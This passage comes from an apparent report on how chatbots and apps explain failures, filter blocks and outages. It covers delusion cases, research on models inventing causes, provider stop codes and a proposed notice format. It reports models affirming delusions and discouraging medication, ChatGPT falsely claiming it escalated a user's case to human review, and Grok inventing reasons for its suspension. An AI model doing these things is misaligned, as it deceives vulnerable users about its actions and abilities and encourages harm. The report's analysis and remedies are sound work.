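Nobody has publicly established what the message was. A separate safety program may have displayed it and then withdrawn it, or the model may have generated it as part of a reply that an output filter removed. Torres may also have misremembered it, though his description and the chatbot's answer are in the transcript of more than 2,000 pages that the newspaper obtained. The article introduces the episode by saying that ChatGPT seemed to notice a problem, which doesn't identify the part of the product that detected it.

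Torres's delusion began before the vanishing message. By then, according to The New York Times, ChatGPT had already told him that the world was built to contain him, and had advised him to stop taking two medications, use more ketamine and see less of other people. The message might have sent him to a doctor, but he took it as more evidence that he was living in a simulation. That was easy to do because the text disappeared, which is itself a design fault, and because only the model was available to explain the disappearance.

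The reply was not unusual for the time. Vie McCoy, the chief technology officer of an AI research firm, gave 38 major models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as claims to be in contact with spirits. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model when the article appeared, affirmed the claims 68% of the time.

The article also describes Alexander Taylor, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He fell in love with a ChatGPT persona called Juliet and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. Police later shot and killed him during a crisis. A model change or safety block might have prompted his belief, but the article mentions neither, so his case is not evidence about service notices.

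### Names that ended the chat

The "David Mayer" filter of late 2024 reached many more people, and this time service notices were certainly involved. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing the name anywhere in a message ended the chat. Users saw two stock lines, one that sounded like the model and one that sounded like a machine fault, with no indication in either that a rule had matched a name.

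People came up with their own explanations. In five threads on the Reddit forum r/conspiracy, many posters settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that figures in many antisemitic conspiracy theories. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) quotes a user who concluded that ChatGPT would be "highly controlled" to protect people with the means to arrange it. Others guessed that Rothschild had used European privacy law to have his name removed. Asking ChatGPT didn't help, because it replied that it had no restrictions on particular names outside certain privacy and copyright cases.

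The names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, were also among those that set off the filter. Turley had written that ChatGPT once invented a sexual harassment claim against him, which could explain the block, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and did not know why the error occurred. The site's reporters noticed that a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cited work by both men, but they dropped that explanation after trying the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit and getting no errors.

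That is a sensible way to handle a suspicious pattern, but it brought the reporters no closer to the cause, because only OpenAI could see the list. Within days, the company told the press that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake and that it was working on a fix. In that statement, it did not explain how the name came to be flagged or why the professors' names were on the list.

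The users in those threads were right to connect the name with the error. Anyone could reproduce the connection, so seeing it was not apophenia. Their mistake was to then assume that a powerful man was behind the error and to supply his motive. A notice saying that an automatic filter had matched a name would have confirmed the connection. It might not have satisfied people already inclined to suspect a Rothschild, but it would have given everyone else a better explanation to repeat.

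### The chatbot that wrote first

Users can also mistake an error for a deliberate act when the app shows no notice. In September 2024 a Reddit user posted a conversation that ChatGPT seemed to have started on its own by asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. The user asked whether it had messaged first, and ChatGPT answered that it had.

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, which occurred when the model tried to respond to a message that had not sent correctly and appeared blank. As a result, the model either gave a generic reply or drew on ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from earlier chats.

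To the user, this was more convincing than any frozen reply, because tools do not start conversations. Yet the cause was ordinary. A message failed, and the model then replied to nothing. The app hid the failed message and showed only the reply. The model's cheerful confirmation added a false statement to a misleading screen. Nothing suggests that the user was ill or unreasonable. Most people who saw a greeting about their own life at the top of an empty chat would conclude that the chatbot had decided to write to them.

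### What clinicians have reported

By 2026 psychiatrists were publishing accounts of delusions involving chatbots, often under the informal label "AI psychosis". Few of these accounts are directly relevant to service notices.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the most relevant patient, a 19-year-old man treated for a first episode of psychosis. He reported receiving coded messages in online media that guided him on a "mission", and he avoided drinking water for fear of "dissolving the messages". These are ideas of reference, and a patient who has them could easily find a code in an error number. But his began before he used a chatbot heavily, and the case report does not mention an error, block or outage. The chatbot, which he called Noah, harmed him through ordinary replies, agreeing that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraging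 him to skip doses of his medication.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript, which is rare. The patient, a man in his 30s, became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic drug. Shah and Morrin suggest that flattering replies may strengthen aberrant salience by making a person's thoughts feel even more significant. They consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. In this case too, the material for the delusion came from the model's replies.

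*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish review of psychiatric notes that identified 38 patients with harmful effects from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. It also describes a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot while she was short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants.

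*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) sorts published cases into four themes: grand missions, sentient or godlike AI, romantic attachment, and persecution or conspiracy. Errors and blocks are not among the themes, although they could contribute to at least the second and fourth. Most of the cases came from news reports, and reporters were not trying to record which service notices the person had seen, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that notices played no part. Tong and colleagues also point out that people with psychosis have worked new technology into their delusions for more than a century. An error message may therefore appear in the delusions of someone who would have become ill anyway.

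OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin convert to 560,000 people. The figure comes from an automated analysis of conversations, so it counts signs in text, not diagnoses, and does not show whether the chatbot caused, worsened or only recorded the symptoms. If each of these people sent only 20 messages a week and 0.5% failed, as in the invented example above, they would meet a total of 56,000 failures a week, so even a very rare misreading would happen regularly.

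Olisaeloka and colleagues want chatbot makers to tell users when and why safeguards activate. That should help someone who wonders why an answer froze. It may do less for someone who is already sure they are being watched, because a correction does not change a fixed belief, and an honest notice that a program has checked their message can seem to confirm it.

The team treating the 19-year-old faced a similar difficulty and avoided debating whether Noah was right. They talked about concrete harm, for instance telling him they were worried about how stopping his medication had affected his health. In weekly sessions they also explained that chatbots are programs inclined to agree with their users, not sentient clinicians. His conviction weakened over about three months. He was also receiving long-acting antipsychotic injections during that time, so it is impossible to say how much the explanations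 contributed.

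## What the model says about failures it cannot observe

When a reply breaks off, it is natural to ask the chatbot why. The model can nearly always produce an answer, but it cannot observe the classifier, server or connection that caused the failure. It may therefore make up a cause, as ChatGPT did when it told Eugene Torres that "the Pattern" had deleted a message from his screen.

### How an invented reason comes about

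Suppose a parent asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. An output classifier stops the reply halfway, the app removes the text, and the parent types, "Why did you stop?"

The block happened outside the model, which may have received no feedback about it. The model also did not detect the reply vanishing from the screen, because it runs only when the app calls it to generate text.

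The app sends the model a context, which is all the text the model works from: the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any added material. After a classifier blocks a reply, the context may contain part of the reply, no reply, or the stock line "I can't help with that right now", stored as though the model had written it, depending on the app. The context doesn't include the fact that a classifier stopped the reply unless someone has built the app to add it.

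The model then generates a likely continuation. The parent's question is worded as if the model stopped for a reason, and the conversation is about poison gas. "I stopped because I was concerned about safety" fits both. A dropped connection could have left an identical context, in which case the model would be just as likely to give that answer. Its reply also becomes part of the context, so if the parent follows up with a question such as "What exactly worried you?", the model will probably elaborate on the invented reason.

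A model may also go along with a user's false premise. In *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, the writer falsely told ChatGPT that it had once urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologized. The post is humorous and doesn't measure how often this happens, but a frightened user who asks "Who made you delete that?" also implies that someone made the model delete something, and the model may continue from that premise.

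### What models can report about themselves

Models seem to have only a limited ability to examine their own workings, so they may have to guess about failures. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability at Anthropic by inserting the pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. Even when they were right, the rest of their description may have been made up.

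Newer models may be better at introspection, but even a model with perfect knowledge of its own activations would not find a filter block there, because the block happens outside the model.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a reply where it did not belong, and Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from just before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. If an app stores a stock refusal as the model's own words after a question about poison gas, the refusal is much less out of place than "bread", so the model may well defend it as its own decision, though Lindsey did not test that.

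Models can also give a false reason when the true one is in text they have processed. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They edited the reasoning that a model generates before its answer, inserting a reason to leave out an expected name. When the answer omitted that name, they asked the model why.

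| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason ("I hate humans") | Disclosed a mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise the models typically gave respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. After a filter block, the model usually has even less information about what happened.

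Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions instead of explanations. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, such as how often each abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no relation to their behavior (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. If explanations of failures work the same way, a user who asks why ChatGPT stopped will get a general theory of why AI assistants stop.

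Models seldom suggest that something else is at fault, although the evidence is thin. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed writers' ages, learned the right answers and then had to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 explanations. The mistakes were their own, so this doesn't show what they would do if a server were at fault.

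### Six explanations for one suspension

On August 11, 2025, the social network X suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users said it was gone for less than half an hour, according to Gizmodo (2025). When it returned, they asked it what had happened.

Grok called a screenshot of its suspension a fake and said it was fully operational. In other replies, it attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, or to X's rules on hateful conduct. *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) also describes a reply in French that blamed its use of US homicide statistics by race, and one in Portuguese that suggested "bugs or mass reports". Grok told a reporter for the news agency AFP that a July update had loosened its filters and that its blunter answers had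 then triggered flags for hate speech. It added, "Musk and xAI are censoring me."

Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reported that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the matter down, and X gave no official explanation, so one of Grok's explanations may be correct, but users could not tell which from the replies. Someone who saw only the reply about censorship had a complete explanation with someone to blame, while someone who asked in Portuguese might have blamed a software bug.

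Readers can also mistake chatbot replies of this kind for official statements. Gizmodo's article seems to attribute the explanation "inappropriate posts" to X, though the phrase appears in one of Grok's own replies. The confusion is understandable because xAI publishes its statements through the same account. A month earlier, the company had used it to apologize for antisemitic posts, which it blamed on an update to code "upstream" of the bot, separate from the language model. Readers can judge only from the wording whether an employee or the model wrote a given post.

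### The "rare temporary generation glitch"

The same confusion happened again a year later on a larger scale. From August 19, 2026, some people using Grok Lite, a web version of the chatbot, received strings of unrelated words. One user who asked for a PDF got a reply that began "match it without and your they and two for planets".

An explanation soon circulated that the "pure word salad" was a "rare temporary generation glitch", that the official status page showed no incidents, and that a fresh chat would usually clear the problem. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presented this as a company statement. Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) also reported that xAI had described the bug as rare and temporary. *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, an entry in the OECD's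 database of AI incidents, says that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. The database marks that summary as AI-generated.

The words almost certainly came from the chatbot. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* reports that the Grok account posted them in reply to a user's complaint, which is how the chatbot normally answers people on X. An employee could have typed the reply, but none of these reports names one. Gizmodo compared asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning to "asking a dog to do math".

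The reply also had little to support it. The American Bazaar noted that the complaints concerned Grok Lite and that no similar reports came from Grok on X, so the working version was explaining a fault in another one. It called the glitch "rare", but nothing suggests that it could count the affected conversations. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. Within days, press reports and a public database presented this guess, made in reply to one complaint, as the company's official position.

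### The reports that ChatGPT never filed

Models also describe actions inside the company that never happened. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about three weeks believing he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged the belief over more than a million words of conversation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

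After Brooks realized that the formula was a delusion, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation immediately. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag" and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update some hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

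ChatGPT could not request a human review. It also could not see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation, so it had no basis for confirming or ruling out a flag. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler by email. Adler had worked there for four years and knew how the systems operated. But he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the replies were so adamant he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left.

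A user who believes such a claim may see no need to make a real report. Brooks was skeptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team himself. Its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

Other distressed users have received similar false claims. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 had received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, the figure doesn't show how common this is among other users.

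*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 293 ordinary requests for later action, such as "Have someone contact me about this charge." Four small open models with no tools promised something they could not do in 37.2% of their replies and claimed to have already done it in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. OpenAI's far more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% and never falsely claimed a completed action in its 5,860 replies across all the setups.

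GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the replies, including its own. A comparison with human judgments suggests that the grading was too strict, but even after the most cautious correction, the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time. Strong current models are therefore probably less likely to invent an escalation than the model Brooks used. However, Tang and colleagues tested single requests, while Brooks's request came at the end of a very long conversation full of false claims.

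### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to put a short record of the failure into the model's context. After the parent's blocked reply, the record might read, "A safety filter outside the model stopped the last reply after 40 words. The app removed the text and showed the user a notice." The second sentence matters because the model has no other information about what was on the screen.

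A simpler measure is to tell the model what the product can do. According to Tang and colleagues, companies describe tools to their models but almost never tell a model whether it will run again after a reply. A model cannot reliably learn what a product can do from training, since two apps built on the same model may have different tools, as *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of features, making truthfulness about their own abilities part of the written principles for their behavior, and testing for it regularly.

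In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a short paragraph of such facts cut the small models' failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 4.4% to 1.7%. But Grok could not have learned from general facts why X suspended it. To explain a particular event like that, a model needs a record of it.

A record is easy to include, but the failed component has to pass on the true cause, and someone has to build that connection. Users may also get the model to repeat the record, so the record should not explain how to evade a filter. Hao and colleagues found that a model may give a different cause even when the true one is in its context. Their models disclosed mild reasons much more often than shameful ones, which suggests that a model is more likely to report the true cause if the record is worded neutrally. In a small case study, they also found that models treated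 the same text as the user's wish when it was in the user's message and as their own decision when it was in their reasoning. The record should therefore go into the context as information from the product, never as something the model generated.

Another remedy is to train the model to say that it cannot see why a reply stopped. GPT-6.1 Sol openly declined 81.6% of the requests it had no tools to carry out, which suggests that a model can learn this kind of restraint. Only the company that trains the model can do this, so app developers have to rely on instructions, which can make a model too cautious. When Tang and colleagues strictly forbade the small models to promise anything they had not arranged, unnecessary refusals rose by 8.8 percentage points in a setup with a working reminder tool. A model taught to disclaim all knowledge might also ignore a record in its context, or deny responsibility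 for its own refusal even though it can read that refusal in the conversation.

A status lookup would let the model check whether the service is working, but it can miss faults. In its reply about the gibberish, Grok cited a status page with no incidents while users were posting screenshots of the fault. Status pages report on whole services, so they usually miss a problem that affects only some users, and they never show that a classifier blocked one parent's question. The lookup also adds a delay and may be down during an outage.

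The model may also claim to have looked something up when it hasn't. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot about seller fees on an online marketplace and then tried to verify the answer. The chatbot replied that it had checked the marketplace's help pages that day, which it had no means of doing. A separate warning system caught the false claim. An app can avoid this by running the lookup itself and adding the result to the model's context, instead of leaving the model to decide whether to check.

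The last option is for the app to answer instead of the model. If the parent asks "Why did you stop?" straight after a block, the app can show fixed text written by staff. Fixed text cannot begin to reflect the user's delusion, and its meaning will be the same in English and Portuguese unless a translator makes a mistake. An app can store it on the device, so it also works when no model is available. But the question is hard to recognize. A rule that looks for certain words will miss "what happened to you just now?" and may interrupt a role-play in which one character asks another why he stopped. The answer can also only be as accurate as the app's information about the cause.

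A compromise is to let the model answer and have a second program check the reply before the user sees it. Tang and colleagues' checker had the model rewrite any reply with an impossible promise or a false claim, which reduced the failure rate without tools to about 3%. Unnecessary refusals rose by only 0.8 points in the setup with reminders, but by 5.0 in one where the model could save memories. The same checker also graded the rewritten replies, which probably makes the result look better than it is. People who labeled a sample agreed with only 69% of the failures the checker flagged. The check also delays every reply, which is a real drawback in an app that uses streaming.

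For a known filter block or error, it is probably best to show fixed text first and put a record of the same facts in the model's context so it can answer any questions that follow. The text and the record should come from a single source. Otherwise the notice may say that a filter caused the failure while the model says it was the connection, and the user again has to decide which explanation is right.

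## Carrying the true cause from the failed component to the screen

An accurate notice starts with a cause code, a machine-readable label for the reason a reply stopped or failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all send such codes to developers, but a code can lose its meaning at several points on the way to the user.

### The codes

A developer's app reaches a model through an API, an interface for sending requests from one program to another. Each response has a web status code, a three-digit number that shows whether the request worked. A 200 means success, codes in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request or the account, and codes in the 500s mean a problem at the company. A successful response also has a stop code that shows why the text ended.

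The table combines codes from OpenAI's *Chat*, *Get a model response* and *Error codes*, from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and *Claude API errors*, and from Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*. Google's page lists no status codes. Meow Apps, which makes chatbot software for websites, mentions the 503. The other numbers in that column follow Google's convention across its web services.

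| What happened | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply ended normally | `stop` | `end_turn` | `STOP` |
| The reply hit a length limit | `length` or `max_output_tokens` | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| A filter stopped the reply | `content_filter` | `refusal` | `SAFETY`, `BLOCKLIST`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and others |
| A policy check rejected the request | `invalid_prompt`, `bio_policy` or `cyber_policy` | `refusal`, with no text | Similar codes in a separate field, plus `JAILBREAK` |
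| The model declined in its own words | Text in a field named `refusal` | Ordinary text | No code listed |
| Too many requests, or a spent budget | 429 | 429 | 429 |
| The servers are overloaded | 503 | 529 | 503 |
| The request took too long | `APITimeoutError` | 504, sometimes 500 | 504 |
| Something else broke at the company | 500 | 500 | 500 |

OpenAI uses `refusal` to mark a message in which the model itself declines, while Anthropic uses it to mark a block by a classifier. When an Anthropic model itself declines, its refusal comes back as ordinary text. An app that offers models from both companies and treats every `refusal` alike will attribute some of them to the wrong source.

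Filters can also block content for reasons other than safety. Anthropic usually sends a category with each block. One category, `frontier_llm`, covers requests that could help build competing AI models, which the company restricts under its commercial terms. Google's `RECITATION` means the text may be copied from a source. "Blocked for safety reasons" would be false in both cases. Another of Anthropic's categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning. Wording in the developer's instructions can trigger it, so the user may not have caused the block.

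### Where the cause gets lost

Some error codes cover several causes. OpenAI returns 429 when requests arrive too fast, but also when the developer has run out of prepaid credit or reached one of three limits on spending and usage. Waiting a few seconds helps only in the first case. In the forum thread *API error codes (in JSON response, not HTTP status)*, a developer asked how to tell the cases apart to know when to suggest that users try again. OpenAI now gives the billing problems separate codes, such as `credit_balance_exhausted`, so an app can identify them if it reads more than the number 429.

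An app that receives a 429 can also wrongly tell a user that they caused it. OpenAI sets rate limits for a developer's organization or project, not for each user, so someone who has sent one message all day may see "You are sending requests too quickly" because thousands of other people are using the same app.

On some of its services, OpenAI used to return the same error, a 503 named `slow_down`, when a developer's traffic rose too fast and when a model was overloaded. According to its rate limit guide, it now returns a 429 for the rise in traffic and a 503 named `server_is_overloaded` for the overloaded model. But its list of error codes still has "503 - Slow Down" for rising traffic, so a developer who reads only that list may write the wrong notice.

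Google's `OTHER` is harder to interpret because, as a reason for blocking a prompt, it can refer to the prompt's language or to harmful content. Someone writing in an unsupported language and someone asking how to poison a neighbor could get the same code, and the app can tell the two cases apart only if the accompanying message includes the specific cause.

A policy block can also look like a programming mistake. The thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* reproduces an OpenAI error for a prompt "flagged as potentially violating our usage policy". The error's general type was `invalid_request_error`, which sounds like a badly formed request. Only the message and the narrower code, `invalid_prompt`, indicated the real cause.

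The companies' own documentation sometimes attributes a filter's action to the model. Anthropic's table of stop codes explains `refusal` as "Claude declined to respond", and its sample program prints "Claude was unable to process this request", although the same page states that safety classifiers return this code. A separate Anthropic guide to billing calls the event a "classifier block", which is clearer. Google begins most of its descriptions of filter codes with "The model stopped generating because". A developer who copies these phrases into an app will tell users that the model made the decision.

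Other apps never read the stop code. Anthropic returns a filter block with status 200, so an app that checks only failed requests will miss it. One of Anthropic's sample functions checks for five stop codes and treats all others as normal, returning the text or, if there is none, an empty string. If Anthropic added a new stop code for an interruption, an app built on that sample would show a blank reply or present a fragment as the whole answer.

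A chatbot can appear to go silent for several reasons. In the forum post *Responses API* (2026), a developer reported that some OpenAI models could use up the length limit on internal reasoning and return no message. The response included the reason, but an app that displayed only the text would show nothing. Anthropic's models sometimes return an empty reply with the normal code `end_turn`, typically after using a tool. When a delayed reply fails one of OpenAI's extra safety checks, none of its text appears.

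Many developers put other software between their app and the model. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, reduces all their stop codes to the five in its *ChatFinishReasonEnum*: `stop`, `length`, `tool_calls`, `content_filter` and `error`. Google alone has 17 stop codes. Blackbox AI's *Completions Response Format* explains that the original code remains available in a separate field, so an app can still look it up. The programming library described in docs.rs' *Enum StopReason* converts every code it does not recognize to `Other` and keeps no copy of the original.

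The true cause is lost completely when a filter puts a stock sentence in the reply and labels it as normal text. If the parent asking about household cleaners gets "I can't help with that right now" from a filter, with the code `stop`, no program further along can distinguish the response from a model refusal. Whoever runs the filter has to return a separate code along with the replacement sentence.

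### A standard form for failure reports

*Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (RFC 9457) is an existing web standard for reporting failures in a structured way. The Internet Engineering Task Force issued it in 2023 to replace a 2016 version. It defines five labeled fields that a server can send with a web error, and developers may add their own. Programs must ignore added fields they do not recognize, so older apps keep working when a company adds a new one.

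A chatbot would need four more fields. The last column below shows possible values after a filter has stopped the parent's reply.

| Field | Origin | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `type` | RFC 9457 | An address that identifies the kind of problem | `/problems/filter-block` |
| `title` | RFC 9457 | A short summary, the same for every problem of this kind | "A filter stopped the reply" |
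| `status` | RFC 9457 | The web status code | 200 |
| `detail` | RFC 9457 | An explanation of this particular case | "Stopped after 40 words" |
| `instance` | RFC 9457 | An address that identifies this particular case | `/failures/7F3K` |
| `component` | Added | The part of the product that acted | Content filter |
| `content_involved` | Added | Whether the user's content played a part | Yes, exact passage unknown |
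| `retry` | Added | Whether trying again will help | After editing, or with another model |
| `reference` | Added | A short number to quote to support staff | 7F3K |

The `content_involved` field helps prevent error messages that imply the user's words caused a connection failure, or that call a failure random when the user's message triggered a classifier. It needs an "unknown" value, because a block may come from an attached file or the model's reply rather than from anything the user typed.

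The `retry` field needs more values than yes and no, because a user might have to wait, edit the message, change models or give up. For some temporary errors, OpenAI sends a minimum waiting time in seconds, which an app could show as a countdown. OpenAI warns that this number does not mean a retry can fix a billing problem.

Parts of such a report already exist. Anthropic's errors include a type, a message and a request ID that its support staff can use to find the case. When OpenAI's monitoring system stops an agent, the error can include a public explanation and a classification such as "potentially unintended destructive activity". Neither report has a field for the component that acted, so the developer has to infer it from the code.

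RFC 9457 fits chatbots imperfectly because it is meant for responses with an error status. Anthropic's filter blocks have status 200, and a streamed reply can fail after the server has sent a 200, as can happen with OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error. The standard lets developers embed its fields in other formats, so an app could receive the same report as the last item in the stream. It also cautions against exposing internal details that would help an attacker, and a chatbot company has to decide separately how much of the report to show.

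### From code to notice

An app with such a report, or even with only the raw codes, can choose a notice by going through these steps in order and stopping at the first that applies:

1. If the app could not reach the service, show a connection notice.
2. If an error arrived, before or during the reply, look for its specific code and use the status number only if there is none. Show the matching notice for a limit, an overload, a timeout, a billing problem or a policy block. If several causes remain possible, go to step 7.
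3. If the stop code means that a filter acted, show a filter notice. Mention the topic only if the code identifies it.
4. If the stop code means that the reply reached a length limit, keep any text and mark it as incomplete.
5. If the stop code means that work is still in progress, for instance because the model has called a tool, continue without a notice.
6. If the stop code is normal and there is text, show it as the model's reply, even if the model declines the request in it.
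7. In every other case, show a "cause unknown" notice and save the original code for the engineers.

Errors come before stop codes because a response can start successfully and then fail. A normal stop code with no text goes on to step 7, so the app doesn't display an empty bubble.

A "cause unknown" notice tells the user only that the reply failed or stopped early and that the app recorded no usable reason. It can also include a retry option and a reference number. The app should not guess the cause from the subject of the conversation, the status page or the previous failure.

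Guessing that the filter caused a failure that has no code can be wrong more often than right, even when filter blocks are far more common than technical failures. The invented user from earlier sees an average of 1 filter block and 0.1 technical failures a day after emotionally charged messages. A notice that always named the filter as the cause would be right about 91% of the time. But filter blocks normally come with a code, and broken connections often do not. If 2% of the blocks and 30% of the technical failures lack a code, the user sees an average of 0.02 blocks and 0.03 technical failures a day without one. Naming the filter in those cases would be right only 40% of the time, and the people shown the wrong cause would be those writing about things like a death or a breakup.

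A lazy team could let step 7 become the catch-all message it was meant to replace. Tracking how often users see that message and which saved codes trigger it would reveal the problem. New codes will also appear. Anthropic tells developers that its list of error types may grow, and OpenAI requires apps to accept new classifications for stopped agents.

### Two interrupted answers

Suppose the parent's app uses an Anthropic model, and a classifier stops the answer about cleaning products after 40 words. The last part of the stream contains the stop code `refusal` and a category, here `general_harms`, which covers policy areas without a category of their own. Anthropic notes that harmless work can trigger this category. The code does not identify the passage that set off the classifier.

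The app removes the partial answer, as Anthropic instructs, and fills in the report in the table above. Step 3 then selects the filter notice, which could reasonably read, "An automatic filter stopped this reply. You can edit your message or try another model. Reference: 7F3K." This names the component and the next step without suggesting that the parent asked something improper.

The app also has to repair the conversation it sends to the model. Anthropic warns that if the blocked exchange stays there, later requests will also be blocked. Without the repair, the parent could type "Hello? Are you still there?" and get another filter notice, which would look very much as if the chatbot were deliberately ignoring them. Replacing the blocked exchange with a neutral record of the failure solves this.

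Now suppose the answer again stops after 40 words, but the stream just ends. Anthropic fills in the stop code only near the end of a streamed reply, so the app has 40 words and no code. The connection may have dropped, a server may have failed, or a classifier may have acted just before the final data was lost. Nothing in the data supports the last explanation over the others, even though the poisonous subject may suggest it.

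Step 7 applies, and the notice could read: "This reply stopped early, and the app received no reason. You can try again. Reference: 7F3L." The app can provide a reference without knowing the cause because Anthropic sends a request ID at the start of every response, and the app can link its own short reference to that ID. OpenAI advises against automatically repeating a streamed request once some of the reply has arrived, so the app should leave the retry to the parent. If the second attempt produces a filter code, the notice should explain only the second failure, because the first may have had a different cause.

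### When one model reports to another

The cause must pass through more components when an agent hands part of a job to another agent or a tool. Suppose the parent asks an assistant to compare the safety sheets of three cleaners. The assistant hands the job to a research agent, whose search tool returns a 429 error because the developer has run out of credit. The research agent reports that it "was unable to access the safety information". The assistant then tells the parent, "I'm not allowed to look up safety information for these products."

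In this invented example, each model changes the wording only a little, but together the changes turn a billing problem into a refusal. Grok's explanations of its own suspension were guesses of the same kind. In a chain of models, the next model treats such a guess as fact.

The remedy is to have the failure report bypass the models. The search tool creates the report, and the ordinary software that runs each agent attaches it, unchanged, to the agent's text. This software may add an entry, such as "continued without search results", but may not edit earlier ones. The app builds its notice from the first entry, which records where the failure began. The models should also receive a copy of the report.

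Several tools for building agents already support part of this. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* recommends reading the stop code attached to every result, so the calling program doesn't have to interpret a model's description of what went wrong. The Strands Agents framework has separate codes for filtered content, a developer's own policy rule, a streaming classifier and a cancelled task. Featherless AI's *FinishReason* describes software that records the code for every turn, because a program that takes "no more tool calls" to mean "finished" can mistake a truncated answer for a complete one.

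By default, Anthropic pauses a model after ten rounds of certain tool calls and returns the code `pause_turn`. An app that ignores this code will present half-finished research as the result. Anthropic's service for hosted agents can return the normal code `end_turn` for a turn that a classifier has blocked, so developers also have to check a second field.

Users do not need a notice for every failure in a chain. If the first search fails and a second one succeeds, a notice would only confuse the parent. But if a search never worked and the comparison therefore covers two cleaners instead of three, the parent needs to know, and the assistant's summary may not mention it. The app can decide whether to show a notice by checking whether a later attempt at the failed step succeeded.

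Some stops result from what the agent did rather than what the user wrote. When OpenAI's monitoring system for agents ends a conversation, the API returns the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. Showing this as an ordinary policy block would wrongly imply that the user asked for something forbidden. The system monitors the agent as it works instead of approving each step in advance, so the agent may have changed files before the stop. OpenAI recommends reviewing the work already done.

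Error reports about agents also need a field for actions already completed. If a timeout occurs just after an agent submits a payment, a "Try again" button could make the user pay twice. `retry` should be set to "unknown" until a program has checked whether the payment went through.

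## Wording the message

Even when an app can detect that a classifier stopped a reply, its developers still have to word the notice. Programmers faced the same task with error messages long before chatbots existed, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was writing about it in the 1970s. His advice is still a good starting point for service notices, and it includes an early objection to computers that call themselves "I".

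### From "FATAL ERROR" to useful instructions

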